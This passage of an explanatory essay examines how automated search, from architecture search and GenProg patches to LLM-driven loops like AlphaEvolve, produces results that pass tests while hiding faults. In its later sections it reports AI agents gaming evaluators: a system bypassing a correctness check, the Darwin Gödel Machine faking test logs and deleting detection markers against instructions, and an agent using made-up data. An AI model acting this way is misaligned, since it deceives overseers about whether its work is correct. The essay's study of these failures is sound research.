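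If the explanation is right, networks that were more accurate early in training also tended to be more vulnerable, so searching harder for early accuracy made the resulting networks more vulnerable.

### Stronger attacks change the ranking

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) compared five hand-designed networks with at least four searched ones on each of four image collections. They used a weak attack, which alters the picture in one step, and stronger attacks, which alter it in many small steps. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks classified correctly.

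| Networks | Ordinary pictures | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hand-designed | 93.5–94.8 | 50.1–53.5 | 20.0–26.2 |
| Five searched | 96.9–97.9 | 51.7–66.1 | 3.2–11.1 |
| Random cells from the DARTS menu | 95.6 | not reported | 14.5 |

The searched networks did worse than the hand-designed ones under the stronger attack, but a developer who had tried only the weak attack would have concluded that the searched networks were safer. Even the hand-designed networks got only about a quarter of the pictures right under strong attack, compared with 94 percent of ordinary pictures. Both kinds had a serious weakness that the usual test did not show, and it was worse in the searched networks.

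Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude from the random cells that the weakness comes from the way programs search, not from the menu of options they choose from. Their figures support the claim about the search. On average, the random cells resisted the strong attack better than the searched ones, though the results varied a good deal between four runs. But the random cells still did worse than every hand-designed network, so something other than the search must also have mattered.

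Size may explain part of the difference between the searched and hand-designed networks. The DARTS networks had about 3.4 million weights, while the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, one of the hand-designed networks, has 11.7 million. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that larger versions of a network usually resist attacks better, up to about 20 million weights. But size cannot explain why the searched cells did worse than random ones, because the random cells were even smaller.

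The pattern is also less clear outside CIFAR. Devaguptapu and colleagues report that hand-designed networks held up better on large or difficult datasets. This is true of the best ones, but on ImageNet two of the five hand-designed networks did worse than every searched network under the strong attack. In a test on 102 kinds of flowers, DARTS beat four of the five hand-designed networks. The network that best withstood the strong attack on ImageNet came from the EfficientNet family, which people made by enlarging a small searched network according to a rule.

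### A whole search space

The results of comparing famous networks always depend on which networks the researchers pick. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided this problem by testing all 6,466 different networks that can be built from a set of five operations. This let them see which networks a search picks and which it misses.

Four search methods chose networks by their accuracy on ordinary pictures. The chosen networks got about 18 percent of pictures right under the strongest attack, while the best network in the search space for that attack got 54 percent. That network may have been worse on ordinary pictures, so a developer would not necessarily have wanted it. The sophistication of the search made little difference, since picking the best of up to 300 random networks gave nearly the same result as the other three methods.

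The shortcut that Pang and colleagues blame cannot be the reason here, because Jung and colleagues used fully trained networks. Instead, their score did not account for attacks. We also can't conclude from these figures that choosing by accuracy made the networks weaker, since an average network in the space might have been no better.

The results were quite different when Jung and colleagues tested the networks on pictures with accidental damage, such as blur, noise and other common defects. The networks that the searches picked for ordinary accuracy got 56 to 57 percent of these pictures right on average, and the best network in the search space got less than 59 percent. Searching for accuracy found nearly the best available protection against accidental damage without measuring it, but missed most of the available protection against deliberate attack. We would expect this if accuracy correlates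 with resistance to blur and noise but not with resistance to attackers.

### Adding robustness to the score

If a score leaves out something important, developers can add it. Jung and colleagues repeated their searches, this time scoring networks by their accuracy under the weak attack. The winning networks' accuracy under the strongest attack rose from about 18 percent to between 21 and 23 percent, still far below the best possible, and their ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The searches had mainly found networks that resist the attack used for scoring.

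Later search methods score networks on both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) report in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* that the network they found this way was the most robust in their comparison, with competitive accuracy. They say this goes against the belief that searched networks lose their robustness on harder tasks. A searched network can therefore be robust if the search selects for robustness.

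The improvement may not come from the layout alone. Ou and colleagues designed their networks for adversarial training, in which the network also trains on attacked pictures. *NERO-Net* (2026) points out that many studies of robust layouts rely on adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much the layout contributed. When Pang and colleagues gave their own networks this training, the DARTS network became about as robust as the hand-designed ones, but some other searched networks were still less robust.

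*HERCULES* (2026), a survey of the field, lists many methods that include robustness in the score, either against attacks or against the small errors of unusual computer chips. One network in the survey classified 79 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly with no attack, 43 percent under a weak attack and 18 percent under a stronger one, so measured robustness still depends heavily on the strength of the test.

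It may be best to search under the hardest conditions one expects. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) tested layouts on a model of a chip that computes with light. Layouts chosen under the worst noise also worked well under milder noise, but the reverse was not necessarily true. Thompson and Layzell used a similar principle for their four-chip circuit.

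These newer studies mostly test whether a search can find robust networks when robustness is one of its goals, and it seems that it can. Pang and colleagues studied searches that didn't aim for robustness, and their result for those searches still fits the later evidence reasonably well.

### Did people understand the hand-designed networks?

People also arrive at hand-designed networks largely by trial and error, as Devaguptapu's group and Jung's group both note, so comparing them with searched networks is not simply a comparison between networks that people understand and networks that they don't. A designer can usually say what each part is supposed to do, but that may not be why the part helps.

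Batch normalization is a good example. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it soon became a standard part of image networks, including the ones that DARTS builds. It rescales the values inside a network to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over each small batch of examples, and the network can then learn a different scale. Networks with this step train much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was that each layer normally has to keep adapting as the layers before it change, and that rescaling gives it steadier inputs.

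Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the rescaling step, so that the inputs to each layer shifted constantly during training. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the networks trained almost as well as they did without the noise, and better than networks without batch normalization. They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change.

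Developers had spent three years using batch normalization with an explanation that was probably wrong, and it had worked well the whole time. If the newer explanation is right and batch normalization works by increasing smoothness, it could carry some of the same risk as searched networks, which Pang and colleagues think are easy to attack because they are smooth. Their comparison can't test this, because both the searched and the hand-designed networks use batch normalization.

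Shazeer found his gated units, whose success he attributed to "divine benevolence", through a small search done by hand. He tried several versions of the gate in one language model, keeping the number of weights about the same, and recommended the versions that scored best. Others adopted them because the gain held up in their own models.

Many published gains do not hold up when the changes behind them are reimplemented. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in a single code base and found that most made no meaningful difference. Gated units were among those that helped, although nobody could explain why. Inventors had given reasons for many of the changes that did not help.

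### Faster training that gets slower

Optimizers have a similar record. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models. Inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers on models of four sizes, carefully tuning the hyperparameters of each, including AdamW.

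The best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion, and the largest language models are far bigger. Tuning also matters, because an inventor who spends weeks adjusting a new optimizer and then compares it with AdamW on borrowed settings is partly measuring the effect of that tuning.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found similar changes with scale in models of up to 720 million weights. Some optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient beat AdamW when each training step covered enough text, but lost this advantage in larger models. Muon also got worse as the models grew, and at the largest scale AdEMAMix and MARS did much better than the others. Ma and colleagues instead found that the fastest optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, all multiply the gradients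 by matrices.

The inventors of these optimizers can write each one down in a few lines and explain why it should help, and the explanation may well be correct. But developers usually can't use it to predict how large the gain will be in a model ten times the size, so they have to measure it again.

Researchers comparing optimizers also have to wait until the end of training. Ma and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, as the learning rate falls. A researcher who compares them halfway through can therefore pick the slower one, for much the same reason that DARTS picks networks that learn fast at the start.

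## Do software fixes found by search hide more faults than human ones?

Program repair comes closer to a fair test of an explanation's value than comparing image networks, which reveals little because nobody fully understood either kind. A person and a search program can fix the same bug, and researchers can run both fixes on held-out tests. The person has usually worked out what was wrong, while the search program has only the test results.

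### How GenProg works

GenProg, the best known of the early repair tools, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for patches, which are small changes to a program's source code. A developer supplies the buggy program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others cover behavior that the patch should preserve.

GenProg first runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that run only in failing tests are the main suspects, followed by those that run in both failing and passing tests. It then makes a population of random patches, which delete suspect statements or copy in statements from elsewhere in the same program. It never writes new code, on the assumption that programs are repetitive, so a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

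GenProg scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes and creates new patches from the higher-scoring ones. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. If it finds a patch that passes every test, it removes the edits that patch doesn't need.

### Fixing a bug by deleting the feature

GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, including the PHP language and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined all 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests GenProg had used to accept them, and only five, covering two bugs, were correct.

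Most of the other 304 passed because of mistakes in the scoring. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could pass with the wrong output. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A patch that damaged PHP badly enough to crash the script could therefore count as a success.

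Of the 110 patches that actually passed, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files. In libtiff, the bug was in a safety check against overly large numbers. The patches removed the whole check, which reopened a hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the victim's computer.

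Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to always be true or always be false, or makes a function return early. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related tools: RSRepair, which makes one random edit at a time, and AE, which does not use randomness.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
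|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletion only) | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

In an earlier experiment, programmers maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones, and with less effort. This is less surprising given that most of the patches just removed code. A one-line deletion is very easy to read, but to see that it is wrong, a reader has to know why the line was there.

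Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those, it produced none. There are two likely reasons. GenProg could only delete and copy code, so few correct patches were within its reach. Also, most of the bugs made only one test fail, and the unpatched program already passed the others, so a patch that was nearly right could score the same as one that did nothing. Prophet, a later tool that learned the typical features of successful fixes from human patches, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs.

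The developers who originally dealt with these bugs usually added or changed program logic, and Qi and colleagues considered the developers' patches typically correct. Two correct fixes out of 105 is a poor record for the search tool, even though the comparison somewhat favors the developers. The benchmark treats their version of each program as the right answer, and 36 of its "bugs" were really deliberate changes to what the program did, which a tool could hardly infer from a few tests.

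### Students against search programs

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran held-out tests on human fixes too. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements. The other set, mostly generated by a tool called KLEE, ran every branch of the instructor's solution.

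The researchers let GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) use the instructor's tests and held out the generated ones. The median patch from each tool passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix it, because a nearly correct program has more working behavior that a careless edit can break.

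One student's function was meant to return the middle of three numbers. It failed when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. For this example, the researchers swapped the two sets of tests and gave GenProg the six generated ones. One resulting patch added a rule that if the second number is smaller than the first, the function should usually return the third. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first. Its numbers were 2, 0 and 1, so the third number was the right answer. The patch passed all six tests, but the function now failed on some inputs that the student's original had got right. For example, it returned 8 for the numbers 6, 2 and 8, and 2 for the numbers 8, 6 and 2.

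The students' own fixes overfitted too. Students could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission they saw how many of the instructor's tests their program had passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions often failed held-out tests. The median student fix did slightly better than the median patch from either tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

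Smith and colleagues point out that beginners fix programs in many ways, from careful reasoning to changing things at random. The comparison is therefore not a clean one between understanding and blind search. A student who keeps making changes until more tests pass is doing much the same thing as GenProg. The result is good evidence that people's fixes can hide faults when a score guides them, but weak evidence about professionals, who know their programs better and work on much larger ones.

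Smith and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to trim GenProg's patches, since a shorter patch might have less room for special cases that satisfy only the known tests. This made no measurable difference. The second was to generate several patches for the same bug and choose each output by vote. This helped little, because the patches tended to be wrong on the same inputs.

### Bugs in real Java programs

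Several of the same researchers later studied repairs to professional software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four repair tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects. At least one tool produced a patch for 106 of the bugs, and the researchers could build thorough independent tests for 71 of those.

Depending on the tool, between 13.8 and 46.1 percent of the patches passed all the independent tests. The average patch passed about 96 percent of the tests, less than the 98.3 percent that the buggy programs had passed before repair. When the researchers took each tool's best patch for each bug, 65 percent of these patches failed to improve the program, and 28.5 percent broke more than they fixed.

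Borrowing from human fixes did not reliably help. SimFix, the best of the four tools, uses patterns from developers' past patches along with similar code from the same project. But Par, the worst, also relies on templates drawn from human fixes.

We can't learn from this study how often professional fixes hide faults. Motwani and colleagues generated their tests from the developers' fixed version and treated its behavior as correct, so the human fix passed every test by definition. If the developers had made a mistake, a tool's patch could even have failed a test because it behaved correctly. Most later studies have the same limitation, because the official human fix is usually the only standard available.

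### Language models that write their own tests

A language model can read a bug report and write new code, which GenProg could not do. But many repair systems still use the model as part of a search. They generate several patches and keep the ones that pass a test, or show the model the failure and prompt it to try again. Bug reports seldom come with a test, so the model often writes the test too.

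*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often patches that pass a model's own tests fail hidden tests taken from the human fix for the same issue. It used 449 tasks derived from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced patches that passed its own tests on 229 tasks, and 50 of these patches (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o's failure rate was 33.0 percent.

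The researchers then had the models revise the patches that had failed the models' own tests. Another 22 of Claude's patches passed those tests after revision, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. This raised Claude's overall failure rate to 25.5 percent, and GPT-4o's rose to 35.9 percent. Telling the models only whether a test had passed, without showing them the test, did not solve the problem.

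In one task, the web framework Django was displaying stored data in the wrong notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The revised patch passed the model's test, which checked a single, ordinary example. But when the data could not be converted to the right notation, the patch showed an empty field, while the hidden test required the data to appear in the old notation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old models. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 11,041 patches from more recent rankings. The patches came from the 30 systems ranked highest at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened, and all had passed the official hidden tests. When Yu's team made the tests stricter, 19.8 percent of the patches failed, and the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one task, Django had to give a database password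 to another program that accepts only text. The official test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were entered as a number.

Newer models still have this weakness, though perhaps less of it. *SpecBench* (2026) compares models on longer programming tasks. Nearly all do very well on the tests they can see. Stronger models' scores drop less on held-out tests, but even the strongest models' scores drop somewhat. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines repairs to programs that broke when a software library changed. GPT-5.6-luna's first repair was right on the hidden inputs in 37 of 45 tasks that involved Python itself. The study covered several models, and some of their wrong repairs passed the visible test because it tried only one input from the affected range, while the hidden tests tried others.

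Many of these failures seem to start with a wrong diagnosis. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the mistakes language models make when repairing programs, and the most common is misidentifying the cause of the bug. Patches that passed the developers' tests but were wrong made up about 16 percent of the mistakes. Some of these patches handled only the exact case in the failing test. Unlike GenProg, a language model can also explain the bug, but its explanation can be as wrong as the patch.

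### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the official tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is faulty. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

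Many of the rejections were for wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, not for hidden faults. In other cases the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else. Human patches did better in this review, but METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas people normally revise their patches after comments from reviewers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

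AI reviewers can also overlook faults that tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django that had all passed the official tests. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests. Opus 5.5 at high effort, the most careful setting, accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, and Haiku 5.5 at low effort, the least careful, accepted 78 percent. When the models rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the actual defect.

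These figures probably overstate the number of real faults. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have called for the behavior that the failing test checked. OpenAI has similarly complained that in benchmarks of this kind, a test written for one fix can reject another that solves the problem equally well. Yu and colleagues read all 500 of their tasks and corrected overly strict tests in 53 before reporting their results. Shen and colleagues later relabeled eight more patches from wrong to correct, mostly because the tests had required details such as the name of a helper function. They also found three patches that had passed the stricter tests but were wrong.

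### What test coverage leaves out

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. If patches overfit because the tests check too little, higher coverage should help, and the first evidence suggested that it did. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests, the resulting patches did worse on held-out tests than patches made with all of the instructor's tests.

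That experiment varied the number of tests but did not measure coverage directly. Motwani and colleagues measured the two separately on real Java programs and found that patches were slightly better when there were more tests, but almost no different when coverage was higher. For GenProg, the share of independent tests that patches passed was about one percentage point lower at 80 percent coverage than at 20 percent.

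The function for finding the middle of three numbers shows how this can happen. The generated tests ran every branch of the instructor's correct solution, yet GenProg's bad patch passed them all. Coverage records only which lines ran, not how many different inputs went through them or whether anyone checked the output.

Low test coverage can still be a useful warning of overfitting. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the model's own test typically ran all the changed lines when the patch was good, but less than 80 percent of them when the patch had overfitted.

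Yu and colleagues had more success with a different method. Their first round of new tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198. They then had a language model write wrong fixes that looked right and passed the existing tests. Writing new tests to catch these fixes raised the total to 251. They needed a correct human fix for every task to tell which of the other fixes were wrong.

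## What changes when AI systems run the search?

Search loops in which a language model proposes the changes can repair bugs. AI companies also use them on the software that trains their own models, so an undetected fault in a change could affect every model they train with that software.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known loop of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with pieces of new code and the old code each should replace. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, runs the scoring function, and stores the result so later rounds can build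 on it. To save time, it can try new programs on easy tests first and drop the ones that do badly.

AlphaEvolve is still an evolutionary algorithm, but a language model proposes its mutations, rather than random changes being made to a string of symbols. It needs thousands of model outputs, while FunSearch, an earlier system that used smaller language models, needed millions.

Google has used several of the results. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a new rule for scheduling jobs in data centers recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. Another change made an important routine in Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Engineers can check a gain like that fairly directly, because the faster routine should give the same answers as the old one.

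Google DeepMind also says the scheduling rule is easier to interpret, debug and predict because people can read its code. Readable code helps, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. People could read D'Amour and colleagues' formulas for eye pressure, but nobody knew which genetic variants mattered.

Specifying what the loop should optimize can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would steer it toward valid solutions.

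### Five minutes of training

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a much smaller loop that runs on one suitable graphics processor. In its introduction, he jokes about a future code base "that has grown beyond human comprehension". For now, an AI agent edits a single file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. After each edit, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures the result. It keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour.

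The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so a lower score means better predictions.

Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster. The larger model served as a kind of held-out test, so the combined gain was probably not just luck. Some of the 20 could still have been useless or slightly harmful.

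Like the shortcut in DARTS, the five-minute limit favors changes that help early in training. It also ties the result to one machine. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model a particular computer can train in five minutes, and that people with different hardware can't compare results. Thompson's circuit also depended on its chip, though less obviously, because the hardware never changed during either search.

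Some critics told Karpathy that this was ordinary automated machine learning under a new name. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They gave each method 24 hours of training time on the same task and repeated every search three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. The table gives average results for some of these methods.

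| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard model-guided search | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

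The agent did much better when it could edit code, but even with the stronger model it only tied with a standard search program that had no built-in knowledge of language models. The difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between repeated searches. In Centaur, which did best, a conventional search program proposes settings and tracks what has worked, and a language model can override it on about 30 percent of tries.

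Ferreira and colleagues did not test architecture search, so Karpathy may be right about that. Claude Opus 4.6 is also several generations old. Still, using reasons does not automatically make a search better.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a program that trains an image classifier. The language model proposes six network blocks instead of three, so that the classifier can learn more complex features. To reduce overfitting, it also proposes switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Both reasons are standard, but the evaluator scores the two changes together. A higher score doesn't by itself show whether both changes helped, or whether either helped for the reason given.

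A person who proposes two changes at once has the same problem. Even a doubtful reason can be useful, because it can lead the search to better candidates than random mutation would, and it gives people something to test.

For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve on mathematics problems and programming contests. A language model sorted every edit by type, and people checked a sample. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers in the program. Edits that changed the algorithm's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were much rarer but more likely to raise the score.

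The researchers then took programs from the middle of some mathematics runs and tuned the numbers in them, using an ordinary model-guided search with 24 tries. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the original run's final score. In one case, the original run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning an earlier program raised its score to 0.886. So on these problems, tuning numbers without adding new ideas could often have achieved as much as the later rounds did.

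They also reran the prompts that had produced 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from what was already in the prompt, and many details of the winning programs were accidental. Those details could still determine where a program fails, as the choice of algorithm did in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks.

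About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. There may sometimes be a good reason to restore a line, but the share of copies grew during nearly every run, which suggests that the systems were not keeping track of why they had deleted lines.

Asking an agent to write down its reasons does not solve this by itself. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code tried to improve 11 published algorithms. It had to record a hypothesis for every attempt and compare the result with earlier ones. It reported success on all 11, each within a working day, but Suwannik did not audit the code or run it independently. Suwannik also had to catch several mistakes. The agent had misidentified some data files and used made-up data in one experiment,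 yet the results looked plausible. Some methods improved the chosen measure while making another worse.

In other cases the reason was probably right. One computational physics program was slow because it solved a harder problem than it needed to, and the agent's version skipped the extra work. Anyone who knows the problem can check this by reading the code. It is much harder to check a claim that a smaller learning rate helped "exploration" or that a larger network learned "more complex features".

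### Cheating the evaluator

Random mutation produced the fast-copying programs that got past Charles Ofria's filter. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code, including code for tests, and can write a program that exploits the evaluator directly.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that repeatedly rewrites routines for graphics processors. Sakana reported that many routines ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside users soon found that one routine with a claimed speedup of 150 times was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. The company withdrew the claims and revised its tests.

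People who understand a task can sometimes spot a wrong result without understanding the solution. For the new routines, an engineer who knows how fast the chip can move data and do arithmetic can calculate an upper limit on speed, and any result beyond that limit must be wrong.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Versions that do well on programming tests become the parents of later versions. Over many rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. But the agent sometimes wrote fake records of tests it had never run, then relied on them as proof that its code worked. The researchers tried to select versions that did this less, using markers in the agent's logs to detect it. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without solving the problem. The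 researchers caught this by looking at the version's changes to its code.

Removing the markers is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Agents can also pick a bad candidate without cheating. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo and colleagues had agents enter old Kaggle contests from the MLE-bench collection. Improving the agents' search method raised the share of contests in which they won a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. The same agents lost slightly more than that gain, 9 to 13 points, by picking the wrong final entries, which was partly bad luck.

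Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. So a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a model that cheats less.

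Even the lowest rate could matter in a long search. If each attempt has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one cheating attempt in 100 is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. In 700 attempts it is over 99 percent. If the cheating works, that attempt probably gets a high score and the search keeps it. The rate in ordinary research may be quite different from the rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but rare cheating matters more in a search than in a single task.

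### Good experiments, weaker judgment

AI agents can be better than experts at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 recruited experts and several models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

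This is good evidence that the newest agents do more than try things blindly. An agent that learns which experiments are worth running needs fewer of them, and with fewer tries it is less likely to pick a change that scored well by chance.

Agents have also improved safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people already knew how to measure these problems, and a search like this can't target a problem that nobody measures. It might have reduced the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update if OpenAI had been measuring it.

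Agents do less well when the task includes deciding what matters. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if they have to judge their own results.

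These findings are reasonably consistent, since TasteVal tests how efficiently an agent gets to an answer, while Epoch's staff also had to decide whether the answer was worth reporting. Epoch's finding raises more concern about hidden failures, because an odd result in one experiment is often the first sign of a fault, and an agent that settles for its first attempt may never investigate it.

### How much frontier progress comes from AI-run search?

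OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

These figures show that OpenAI delegates a lot of research work to AI. They do not show how many of its improvements came from AI, or how many of those came from a loop that keeps whatever scores best. For example, an agent that monitors a training run saves a researcher time without finding anything new.

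Another source of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. For a text of *N* tokens,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token after reading the ones before it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e*ᴸ, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

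In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years before.

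The loss figures can't show whether AI-run research caused the acceleration, because a bigger training run, better data, a person's idea and an agent's idea would all lower the loss in the same way.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw offers a less dramatic explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, gw argues, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, with much more computing power than it could use before. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly described the company's model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. That date is close to where METR's lines meet. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have considered it first.

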